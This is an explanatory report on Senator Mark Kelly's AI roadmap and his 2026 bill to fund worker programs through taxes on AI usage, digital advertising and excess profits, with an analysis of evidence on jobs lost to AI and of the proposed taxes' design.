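# Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap and the bill that followed

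## How the roadmap of 2025 became a bill in 2026

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, released *AI for America*, a policy roadmap for artificial intelligence (AI), on 17 September 2025. Its main proposal is a federal fund, the AI Horizon Fund, which would collect money from the companies that profit most from AI and spend it on workers and on the power and water systems that AI depends on. The roadmap has no legal force. On 24 September 2026 Kelly introduced a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, that would create the fund and three taxes to finance it. The bill has not become law.

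Kelly flew 39 combat missions as a Navy pilot and four space shuttle missions as an astronaut before he joined the Senate at the end of 2020, according to Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave about the roadmap. He may also run for president, which alone would have brought the plan some coverage. Axios' *Mark Kelly* (2025) described him as a potential candidate for 2028 on the day he released the plan, and a year later Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) called him "a much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful".

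People also noticed the roadmap because Kelly said who should pay. *In the News*, a page of clippings and posts that his office compiled that week, leans toward praise. Former president Barack Obama asked for more ideas like these, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu called the report a good starting point. But the page also includes some doubts. Axios reporters saw no clear path to enactment soon, with a White House that favored rapid AI growth. Puck's writer pointed out that few big technology companies, apart from chipmakers, were making a profit from AI. That point is more awkward for Kelly, because he wanted the fund to draw on "enormous profits".

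### What the roadmap proposes

Kelly's central claim is that few of the many AI roadmaps address a hard question: "How will the big ideas be funded and sustained over the long term?" His press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, makes the same argument.

Kelly argues, roughly, that American AI companies lead the world because they could draw on resources they did not build alone, such as skilled workers, good schools and solid infrastructure. He says AI now strains those resources by disrupting jobs and using a great deal of electricity and water. If the resources decay, the companies will run short of skilled staff, power and public support, so he thinks the companies should pay to maintain them. At the Axios summit where he presented the plan, Kelly said more bluntly that AI companies need customers and won't have them if people don't have jobs.

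The industry as a whole may well gain from a healthy workforce, but this gives no single company a reason to contribute, since it would have the same workforce if only its rivals paid. This is the usual reason for a tax. In 2025, though, Kelly was reluctant to use that word. He wrote of "contributions" in the roadmap, and in the summit excerpts in Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI*, he spoke of a partnership between the companies and the public.

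The first of the roadmap's four parts proposes a federal trust fund, a government account reserved by law for a particular purpose and usually financed by particular taxes or fees. Its money would count as mandatory spending, which is set by standing law, so Congress would not have to vote on it each year. Kelly listed possible sources of money: charges for heavy use of power, water and land, a share of the profits from AI-powered advertising tools, or a share of windfall revenue from AI. He gave no rates, thresholds or estimate of the total, and he called the list a starting point for conversation. He suggested starting the fund with money redirected from federal programs that are no longer useful.

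The roadmap's longest part is about workers. It covers students, people whose jobs are changing, and displaced workers, who lose a job because the work is no longer needed or has moved elsewhere. Kelly recommends more union apprenticeships and community college courses, AI training through public job centers, and credentials that employers in other states would trust. He also wants more generous unemployment insurance and better federal data on which jobs AI creates or destroys. He concedes that earlier federal help for people who lost jobs to foreign trade was often underfunded and too often failed them. A dedicated fund would at least address the underfunding.

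The infrastructure part covers data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models and to provide other online services. Utilities usually pay for new power plants and lines by raising rates for all their customers. Kelly wants the companies that need the new equipment to pay for it, so that households don't bear the cost now, or later if the AI boom fades. He also makes recommendations on clean energy, permits, and public reporting of energy and water use.

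Public trust gets the least space, two pages, and a good deal of that is questions about how armies should use AI, how the country can protect children from dangerous products, and who is accountable when an AI system hurts someone. Kelly's most concrete suggestion is to require trusted outside bodies, including government agencies with money from the fund, to test new models for possible misuse before companies release them.

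### From white paper to legislation

Kelly traces the roadmap to his frustration with the Senate. In the Brookings talk, he recalled a session where about twenty people, including Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, each spoke for about five minutes and then left. "Nothing happened," he said. So his office talked to utilities, AI companies and universities and wrote what he calls a white paper. He released it at Axios' AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025. He hoped for Republican support and said only that legislation would come "eventually".

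Six months later, Kelly was still promoting the same document. On Monday 9 March 2026, he wrote on X that "Big companies are signaling they'll use AI to shrink their workforce". He added that too many Americans were already feeling the effects and that his roadmap had solutions. Gairola (2026) covered the post for the financial news site Benzinga in *Mark Kelly Warns Big Companies Will Use AI To Slash Jobs*. The headline has Kelly "unveil" the plan, which wrongly suggests that he first released it in March.

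That Wednesday, 11 March, Kelly explained his views at more length at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He said some chief executives want to use AI so that their staff can do more work, and may even hire, while others want to downsize and save money. He also warned that by 2030 or a little later the country could have "12 million unemployed people", a line that Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026) repeated. But the 12 million in his roadmap are "job transitions", a figure Kelly took from a 2023 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. A transition can be a move from a shrinking occupation into a growing one, with no unemployment in between. Kelly hedged in the same answer, saying that higher productivity has historically brought more jobs and that anyone who claims to know for sure what AI will do is probably lying.

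An audience member asked Kelly whether he could design the fund to discourage companies from cutting jobs in the name of AI. Kelly replied that both companies that grow with AI and companies that use it to shrink their staff should contribute. So the fund he had in mind would help people cope with layoffs but give employers no particular reason to avoid them. The bill's taxes don't seem to discourage layoffs either, since, as Roll Call describes them, none depends on how many people a company lays off.

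When Kelly explained the fund's purpose at Brookings, he talked mostly about electricity. He said the two utilities that serve greater Phoenix provide about eight gigawatts each, and companies that want to come to the area would need another eight from each within five years. The fund would help pay for the plants and lines so that rates would not jump for homeowners and people on fixed incomes. He also promised that the legislation would not be a "messaging bill", one written to make a point rather than to pass.

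One of the roadmap's smaller recommendations then became a separate bill, the AI DATA Act, which Kelly introduced with two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* presents the bill as building on the roadmap. It would authorize and modernize federal surveys of hiring, layoffs and time use so that they can capture AI's effects, according to a June summary by Senator Mark Kelly (2026).

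Kelly announced the larger bill on the Senate floor on Tuesday 22 September 2026. Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes the speech at length. Kelly compared the moment to flying the space shuttle, where a crew has to act when the alarms go off. He attacked the White House for lobbying against regulation and House Speaker Mike Johnson for putting the matter off until after a seven-week recess. "Nobody is steering the ship," he said. Much of his alarm was about safety, and he cited people inside the industry who discuss the chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade. The bill, however, deals with money for workers.

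His reason for making companies pay had also changed. In the roadmap, he argued that paying would protect the foundations of their own success. On the Senate floor, he argued that they should give back some of their wealth because they were getting rich from a technology trained on humanity's "research, knowledge, and work". The roadmap only hints at this argument, in a line about the value of workers' labor to AI development. The newer argument suits a tax better, because companies would owe the money whether or not they gained by paying it. But it gives less support for putting people who lose their jobs first, because the companies would owe something to everyone whose writing and research went into their models.

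He introduced the bill two days after the speech, on Thursday 24 September, with no co-sponsors. On 4 December he was still making the case in TIME magazine. At the Axios summit he had warned that China would lead in AI if the United States lacked the right framework. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Kelly (2026) wrote that if there is a race, its finish line "must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans".

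### What the bill kept, specified and left out

The table compares the roadmap with the bill. Its information on the bill comes from Roll Call's report and Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements that also describe the training programs.

| | Roadmap, September 2025 | Bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | AI Horizon Fund, with money from industry | The same fund |
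| Kept | Apprenticeships, job training, AI literacy | The same aims |
| Made specific | A list of possible revenue sources | Taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits |
| Made specific | Start-up money from outdated federal programs | $30 billion from the Treasury, which the fund would repay over time |
| Made specific | "More generous" unemployment insurance | At least 75 percent of the former wage for 26 weeks |
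| Made specific | Guidance from educators, workers, unions, experts and industry | A council of AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development |
| Added | No equivalent | Grants for paid service jobs that lead to careers |
| Left out | Electricity, water and the grid | No program in Roll Call's account |
| Left out | Safety testing and public trust | No program in Roll Call's account |

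Infrastructure is the largest omission from the bill, and a surprising one after the Brookings talk, though news reports differ on whether the bill covers it. The day before Kelly introduced the bill, O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, reported for the Phoenix station KTAR that the fund would also pay for infrastructure to meet growing power and water needs, as in the roadmap. But Roll Call, which had the bill's text, attributes clean energy and the grid to Kelly's broader plan rather than the bill. Kelly's own announcement has a similar emphasis. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) presents the trust fund as support for workers, jobseekers and communities. The bill's statement of purpose does mention "community benefits", which might leave room for some local projects.

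The bill also changes the plan's revenue sources, dropping the roadmap's charge for using power, water and land and adding a tax on AI usage. Kelly also moved the advertising levy from profits to revenue, so a company could owe it even in a year without profit. That partly answers Puck's objection about missing AI profits, but the objection still applies to the excess profits tax, and Roll Call still judged that Kelly's plan would depend on high profits at the companies it taxes.

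## What is known about jobs lost to AI

Kelly's case for the fund depends on companies using AI to cut jobs. So far, few layoffs can be traced to AI. There is better evidence that companies are hiring fewer people, especially young people in office jobs, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The difference matters because the bill's higher unemployment benefits would go to people who had a job and lost it.

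### The 12 million job transitions

The roadmap's figure of 12 million "job transitions" by 2030 comes from *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. The report came out in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT.

The researchers estimated how demand for each occupation would change between 2022 and 2030, and that 11.8 million people in shrinking occupations might have to find a different line of work. For example, they expected the country to need 1.6 million fewer clerks and 630,000 fewer cashiers. They also expected it to need 3.5 million more health aides, health technicians and wellness workers, but growth like this doesn't reduce the 11.8 million. The economy could therefore gain jobs overall while that many people still had to change occupations. Some of the shrinkage could also happen without anyone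 losing a job, if clerks retired and weren't replaced.

McKinsey did not forecast total employment. When its researchers considered whether generative AI might wipe out jobs, they wrote that their work "does not lead us to that conclusion", although they couldn't rule out short-term losses. So the report doesn't support Kelly's talk of 12 million unemployed.

AI is one of several causes of the 12 million job transitions in McKinsey's model. The others include older kinds of automation, federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy, an aging population, online shopping and remote work. McKinsey doesn't give a separate figure for AI. The closest it comes is an estimate that automation could take over 21.5 percent of working hours by 2030 without generative AI and 29.5 percent with it. Those extra hours don't translate into transitions, because McKinsey expected generative AI mostly to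 change the work of lawyers, scientists and engineers while their occupations kept growing. More than 84 percent of the transitions are in food service, customer service and sales, office support, and production work.

The pace is also fairly ordinary, which makes 11.8 million an odd figure to choose for a warning about unusual disruption. Spread over eight years, it comes to about 1.5 million a year. McKinsey counted 8.6 million workers who changed occupation from 2019 through 2022, 50 percent more than in the previous three years, so the earlier rate was nearly two million a year. McKinsey (2024) later described the American figure as "in line with the prepandemic norm".

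McKinsey has since updated its estimate in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which projects that about 11 million workers may need to change occupation over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending mostly on how fast employers automate. The report estimates that automation could reduce demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. It notes that these figures are model outputs, not observations. Still, it supports Kelly's training proposals more than the old report did, because only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements.

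Other forecasts are much gloomier. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that the country could lose as many as 25 million jobs within five years, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Forecasts vary so widely that it makes more sense to look at what has already happened.

### Layoffs so far

The simplest measure is the number of layoffs that employers blame on AI. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The Economist estimated in early September 2026 that about 200,000 layoffs in the United States had been attributed to AI since mid-2023, compared with roughly a million jobs that AI had created. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) reports both figures. For comparison, American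 employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a normal month.

A survey of workers produced a much larger number. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent had gotten a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, called the result surprising.

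Three percent of the American workforce would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times The Economist's count of layoffs. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The 3 percent amounts to fewer than forty respondents, and people who lose a job often have to guess why. Employers know more about their reasons but don't have to give them. The true number probably lies between the two, and neither method counts people who were never hired.

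Fear of job loss is far more widespread than reported job loss. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a report by the polling firm Gallup, found that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Roll Call cited this poll in its article on Kelly's bill and noted that younger workers worry more. Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 adults by telephone between 3 and 24 August, but only 507 of them had jobs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

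The 27 percent figure also measures worry, and people can worry about quite unlikely events. In a separate series of Gallup surveys, usually only 3 to 4 percent of workers said they were "very likely" to lose their job to new technology within five years. The August poll helps explain why a senator would write this bill in an election year, but it is weak evidence about job losses.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

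Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion about why jobs were lost. The best-known study of them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. Software development and customer service rank high, for example, and nursing aides rank low.

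Researchers found that from late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) describes the pattern as young people failing to get these jobs more than losing them.

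The study is persuasive because the researchers compared jobs within the same company. If a bank has a bad year and freezes hiring, it will have fewer young programmers, but also fewer young tellers and security guards, so the comparison between them will stay about the same. A company's general troubles therefore can't explain the 13 percent. The cause would have to affect young people in exposed jobs more than their colleagues. AI fits that description, but a few other things might too.

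Researchers at Harvard followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They found that the number of junior positions had been falling since 2023 at companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies hired fewer juniors, not because they let more of them go.

Some studies find little or no effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, matched the answers to government records, and found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours through 2024. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT came out than it had in the early years of the internet.

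These results are compatible with the Stanford one. People aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that a 13 percent drop among them would hardly show in a national average. The data in all of these studies end in 2025 or earlier, when AI was much less capable of finishing a long piece of work without help, so a finding of no effect in 2024 is only mildly reassuring about 2026.

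More recently, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, interviewed people at 58 of its American business customers. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 percent after giving the checking to an AI agent. Another stopped needing junior analysts because its executives could query its databases themselves.

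An AI company's customers are not typical employers, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its product saves labor. It benefits less if people believe its product takes first jobs away from graduates, so this finding is a little more credible than most of what vendors publish about themselves.

The work in entry-level jobs may also be changing. In a headline about a study by the consulting firm PwC, Fortune (2026) described AI as turning the entry-level job into "something entry-level workers can't get". If AI does the routine part of a junior job, the rest may require judgment that people mostly acquire by doing the routine work. Senator Mark Kelly had warned in the roadmap that graduates could find it harder to get entry-level positions as AI changed what employers expect of them.

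### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest estimate of missing hires, meaning jobs that employers would once have filled but now don't, is 1.5 million. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published it in November 2026 in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. It would have about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

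The researchers wrote, "The missing workers aren't being laid off. They're not being hired in the first ..." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for a bit less than half of the gap between white-collar employment and its earlier trend. The rest is expected growth that didn't happen.

But the gap alone can't show that reduced hiring is the cause. Employment falls by one whether a company lays off an accountant or doesn't replace one who retires. Separate counts of hiring, layoffs and resignations are needed to tell these apart. The researchers' interpretation is plausible mainly because it is consistent with the Harvard study and the Anthropic interviews.

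The trend line also assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its earlier rate if nothing had changed, but growth might have slowed anyway. The 1.5 million figure is best read as a measure of how unusual the last few years have been, and the researchers caution that AI may not explain all of it.

Their figures on job advertisements more directly suggest an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share across the broader economy had barely changed. The drop is modest, but it is in the industries where one would expect AI to cause one.

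RAISE US has a stake in the issue. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, founded it with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. She runs it as chief executive and has endorsed Kelly's bill. The group started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, so it has a reason to find a problem that education and training might solve. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, ABC News reported, and Brynjolfsson, of the Stanford payroll study, sits on its advisory board. These ties don't make the 1.5 million figure wrong, but they show that the people measuring the problem, the people proposing to fix it and the companies that may be causing it overlap considerably.

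### Why the cause is hard to identify

The main difficulty in measuring jobs lost to AI is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and they especially hurt technology companies, whose investors are paying for profits that are years away. These companies also employ many of the programmers and analysts whose work AI does well. Hiring for such jobs would therefore have fallen at about the same time even without AI.

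Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation for lost technology jobs, but it explains little of why headcount has since fallen behind revenue at nine leading software companies. *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (Poleg, 2026) estimates how many people each company would employ if headcount had kept its old relationship to revenue. In 2022 the companies employed slightly more people than that, and by the end of 2023 the excess was gone. But headcount kept falling behind revenue, and by the end of 2025 it was about 185,000 people, or 16 percent, below the level the old relationship implied. The cause of this later gap could be AI, or it could be investors demanding higher profits.

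Remote work may also matter. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two (1 would mean that both lists put the occupations in the same order). Software developers are near the top of both lists, and janitors and electricians are near the bottom. If companies find it harder to train beginners who aren't in the office, they might hire fewer of them, which would produce much the same data. The Stanford researchers got similar results when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely, which counts against this explanation, but this left few exposed occupations to study.

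Employers' explanations for layoffs are of limited help in counting jobs lost to AI. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are weak may cite AI instead, since it sounds like progress and investors tend to like it. Another who is replacing people with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad press. The first motive raises the count of AI layoffs and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is stronger. Companies don't have to explain a decision not to hire, since, as Neely points out, a hiring freeze requires no announcement and leaves nobody to object.

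Some people may also be leaving their jobs before AI affects them. SmarterArticles retells newspaper interviews with white-collar workers who gave up their careers because they expected AI to erode their work, including a software engineer who joined a police force. These are anecdotes, but each such departure lowers white-collar employment without any action by an employer.

Better data could settle much of this. The most useful data would be records of when each company began using AI and for which tasks, linked to its payroll by age and occupation, with hires, layoffs and resignations counted separately. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall after a company adopts it, in the jobs where the company uses it, and fall less at similar companies that haven't adopted it. If interest rates are the cause, hiring should drop most at companies that depend on borrowed money, whether or not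 they use AI, and recover when borrowing gets cheaper. If over-hiring is the cause, the drop should occur mainly at companies that grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022.

The Harvard study partly does this, but companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have wanted to spend less on staff.

Government surveys don't yet link companies' use of AI to job losses. The roadmap asks the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces the official jobs figures, to track where companies deploy AI and to report in close to real time. Kelly's AI DATA Act would make a start on this. With so much still uncertain, better statistics may well be the cheapest useful part of his program. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes the existing federal data.

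### What missing hires mean for policy

If the harm does fall mostly on people who never get hired, much of the usual help for displaced workers won't reach them. Unemployment insurance pays people who have recent earnings and have lost a job. A graduate who can't find a first job usually can't claim it, and raising the benefit to 75 percent of the former wage wouldn't help, because the graduate has no former wage.

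A charge on layoffs would also miss companies that shrink by leaving posts empty, as would rules that make companies report AI layoffs. The charge might even reduce hiring, because employers who expect to pay for layoffs have a reason to hire fewer people.

There is also no way to identify the 1.5 million people who would have held the missing white-collar jobs. Unlike laid-off workers, they have no lost job to point to, and many are presumably working elsewhere for less money. A program for them therefore could not require applicants to prove that they missed out on a job because of AI. It would have to use criteria that are easier to check, such as age or time out of work, so it would also help many people whom AI never affected. That would make the program more expensive, but it would avoid disputes about causes that nobody could settle.

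The dispute over causes matters when deciding who should pay to help young people who can't find a first job. If AI is closing off those jobs, there is a fair case for charging the companies that profit from it. If high interest rates are the main cause, young people need help just as much, but there is no particular reason to charge AI companies for it, and the problem may pass when rates fall.

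The parts of Kelly's bill that best address a drop in entry-level hiring are those that create a way into work, such as apprenticeships and the grants for paid service jobs. Retraining programs have a mixed record, but a paid first job provides experience that a course can't. The public has an economic reason to help pay for it, because a company that trains junior staff may lose them to a rival just as they become useful. AI makes it tempting for companies to skip that expense and hire experienced people, which works only as long as someone else is still training beginners.

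Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, goes further in an essay that Irwin and Brown describe. He argues that the government should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to compensate people for lost jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs where there are unmet needs, such as in caregiving, education and public services. He points out that when employers compete for workers, people have more job offers and can ask for better pay. That would help both a graduate and a laid-off clerk, and neither would have to show how AI had affected their job prospects.

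There is still a case for higher unemployment benefits. Ramírez and colleagues expect employment to shrink mostly in lower-paid work such as office support, retail and transportation, where millions of people now work and could lose their jobs. Poleg also suggests that many people already hold jobs that their employers could do without but haven't yet cut. If this is right, a recession could quite suddenly push employers from hiring fewer people to laying people off, and it would be better to have the higher benefits in place before then.

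## The three proposed taxes on technology companies

The bill would pay for its programs with taxes on AI usage, digital advertising revenue and AI companies' excess profits. Roll Call describes them as taxes on the largest technology companies, but doesn't give the rates, the size at which a company would start to pay, or any exemptions. The bill's text is evidently more specific, since Gene Sperling praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in an endorsement published by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly.

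Even without the rates, we can ask whether Kelly has picked sensible things to tax. That depends on what he wants the taxes to do. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (2026), complain that lawmakers started arguing about which tax to adopt before settling what the tax was for. A tax can raise money or discourage AI use, but these aims conflict, because a tax that made companies use much less AI would raise little. Kelly mainly wants money, since he has programs to fund and doesn't propose to slow AI down. A good tax for his purposes would take money from the companies that gain most from AI without changing anyone's behavior much.

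### Measuring AI use in kilobytes

The usage tax is the oddest of the three. In a Bloomberg Tax column about the bill, the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure file size, and a small file can take far more computing to produce than a large one.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. At about four characters per token and one byte per character, 10 kilobytes holds about 2,500 tokens of English, or nearly four pages. Pictures and video take up much more space. The sizes in this table are typical, but real files vary a lot.

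| Material | Approximate size | Taxable units |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens of English text | 10 kilobytes | 1 |
| A 300-page contract, as plain text | 600 kilobytes | 60 |
| One high-quality image | 5 megabytes | 500 |
| One minute of high-definition video | 37.5 megabytes | 3,750 |
| The same contract, as scanned pages | 60 megabytes | 6,000 |

If the tax covers what an AI system reads, a law firm would owe a hundred times as much for checking the scanned contract as for checking the plain text. The work and its effect on the people who used to do it are the same in both cases. The firm could avoid almost all of the tax by converting the scans to text first.

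It isn't clear whether the tax would count the data an AI system reads as well as the data it writes. Roll Call says the tax depends on "generated data", but the word "processing" suggests that input counts too. If only output counts, there would be almost no tax on document review and many other office jobs, in which the system reads a great deal and writes a short answer.

Data volume is a poor guide to lost jobs. Suppose an AI system replaces a customer service worker who handled 50 written chats a day, each about 4 kilobytes long. Those chats total 200 kilobytes, or 20 units, a day and 5,000 units over a working year. Someone who generates ten 5-megabyte images also uses 5,000 units.

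The true count for the chats might be higher, because AI systems often reread the whole conversation before each reply and may also write long reasoning that the customer never sees. The law would have to specify whether to count the same text each time the system reads it, and whether hidden reasoning is generated data. If an AI agent rereads the same files 200 times during a programming job, the tax on that job could be 200 times as high under one rule as under another.

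It would also be hard to find a rate that suits both text and images. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens, or 2.5 cents for 2,500. A tax of one cent per unit would add 40 percent to the price of that text and $5 to the price of a 5-megabyte image, which would probably end image sales. A tax of a hundredth of a cent would add a tolerable 5 cents to the image but only 0.4 percent to the price of the text. Since most of the office work that AI might take over involves text, the lower rate would leave the most relevant uses nearly untaxed.

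A fixed charge per unit also takes a larger share of the price of cheap models. At one cent per unit, a model that sells a million tokens for 50 cents would be taxed at 800 percent. The cheap model probably doesn't do twenty times as much damage per dollar of sales. And if prices fall, as they usually have for a given quality of AI, the charge becomes a larger share of the price each year unless Congress keeps lowering it.

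The best argument for taxing AI use by the kilobyte is that kilobytes are easy to count. AI companies already meter their customers' use to bill them, so the tax would need few new records. A tax on actual job losses would be much better targeted, but the government would have to show that AI caused each one, and economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs even for the country as a whole. Gasoline taxes also trade precision for convenience, since they only approximate how much each driver wears out the road but are cheap to collect.

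Bytes also have an advantage over tokens because no company can redefine them. Each company decides how its models divide text into tokens, so it could lower its bill under a token tax by switching to larger tokens. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat with his own proposal for a token tax, would address this by taxing either tokens or AI revenue, whichever is higher. He described the plan to the New York Times newsletter DealBook in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. Companies can still compress files, so a law taxing bytes would have to specify whether to measure data before or after compression.

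The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the broader case for taxing use. It proposes a surcharge at the point of sale whenever someone pays to run a model. It argues that governments could enforce the surcharge with methods they are already developing to track AI chips and data centers, and that the money would go to the place where people use the AI. A company can move its headquarters or patents to a low-tax country more easily than it can move its customers.

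These are good arguments for a tax on usage, but not for measuring that usage in kilobytes rather than dollars. A tax of a few percent on AI sales would be just as easy to calculate and would reflect the value of the work much better, since customers pay more for work that is worth more to them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested something like this in 2025, with about 3 percent of AI revenue going to the government. A sales tax would mainly miss AI that a company uses itself. When Google runs its own model to answer a search, for example, it produces data that could be counted but makes no sale. Congress could tax sales and count data only when there is no sale, which would avoid most of the absurd results with images.

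### Why an AI bill would tax advertising

Companies such as Google and Meta use AI to choose which advertisement each person sees, and they use their advertising revenue to build AI, so an advertising tax is less out of place in a bill about AI and jobs than it looks. The roadmap's version covered only advertising tools that run on AI, but it would be nearly impossible to separate the revenue from those tools from other advertising revenue. Google took in about $265 billion from advertising worldwide in 2024 and Meta about $161 billion, which helps explain why Kelly would want to tax it.

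Economists argued for taxing digital advertising before ChatGPT existed, for reasons that have little to do with jobs. Paul Romer, the 2018 Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a tax on revenue from targeted advertising in 2019. Companies that depend on advertising earn more when people spend longer on their sites and give up more personal data. Romer thought this encouraged the companies to spy on people and promote whatever kept them watching. A tax would push companies toward charging for subscriptions instead, and higher rates for larger companies would give them a reason to stay smaller or break up.

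Daron Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson have proposed a much heavier tax, which would take half of a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. A House bill described in *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (Office of Congressman Jake Auchincloss, 2025) would set the same rate but start at $2.5 billion.

Another, more technical argument suits Kelly's purpose better. Showing one more advertisement costs a platform almost nothing, so the price and number of advertisements that maximize revenue also maximize profit. They would still maximize profit if the government took 5 percent of the revenue. In theory, then, the tax would reduce what the owners keep and change little else.

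A tax on revenue ignores platforms' costs, such as running data centers and paying the people who make videos. Suppose two companies each take in $10 billion from advertising and the tax rate is 5 percent, so each owes $500 million. That is an eighth of the profit for a company that made $4 billion, but all of it for one that made $500 million. Exempting smaller companies would help, but large companies can have low profits too.

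The greater weakness is that advertising revenue has little to do with who is replacing workers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sells hardly any advertising. A company that sells AI agents to employers so that they can hire fewer clerks might owe no advertising tax, while a social network would owe a great deal even if it had never eliminated a job. Among AI developers, the tax would favor those that charge subscriptions over those that offer a free chatbot with advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in early 2026. Romer would presumably approve, but this would make AI less accessible to people who can't pay.

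It would be fairer to judge the tax as a way of raising money, because big advertising platforms are profitable now and could plausibly benefit from AI.

 

### Maryland's tax and its lawsuits

Maryland is the best American test of such a tax so far. In 2021 its legislature overrode a veto to create the country's first state tax on digital advertising, which funds schools. The tax applies only to advertising revenue from Maryland, but the rate depends on a company's worldwide revenue, rising from 2.5 percent for companies above $100 million a year to 10 percent for those above $15 billion. Broadcasters and news organizations are exempt. The state expected to collect as much as $250 million a year.

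Companies sued almost at once. In October 2022 a county judge struck down the tax in a case brought by Comcast and Verizon. She held that it violated the First Amendment, interfered with interstate trade, and broke a federal law against state taxes that discriminate against internet commerce. Maryland's highest court threw out her ruling in May 2023 because the companies should have taken their complaint to the state's tax authorities first. It did not decide whether she was right. The dispute moved to the Maryland Tax Court, and the state kept collecting the tax, which it might have to refund.

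Maryland had also barred companies from passing the tax on to advertisers as a separate fee or line item. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the ban violated the First Amendment because it stopped companies from telling customers why their prices had gone up.

Most of the legal problems with Maryland's tax wouldn't apply to a federal one. The law on internet commerce and the limits on taxing interstate trade restrict states, and Congress can tax advertising nationwide without determining which state an advertisement appeared in. The free speech arguments could still apply. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because it fell on only a few large newspapers, and a federal tax on a few large platforms could face the same objection. A federal ban on itemizing the tax would probably fail for the same reason as Maryland's ban.

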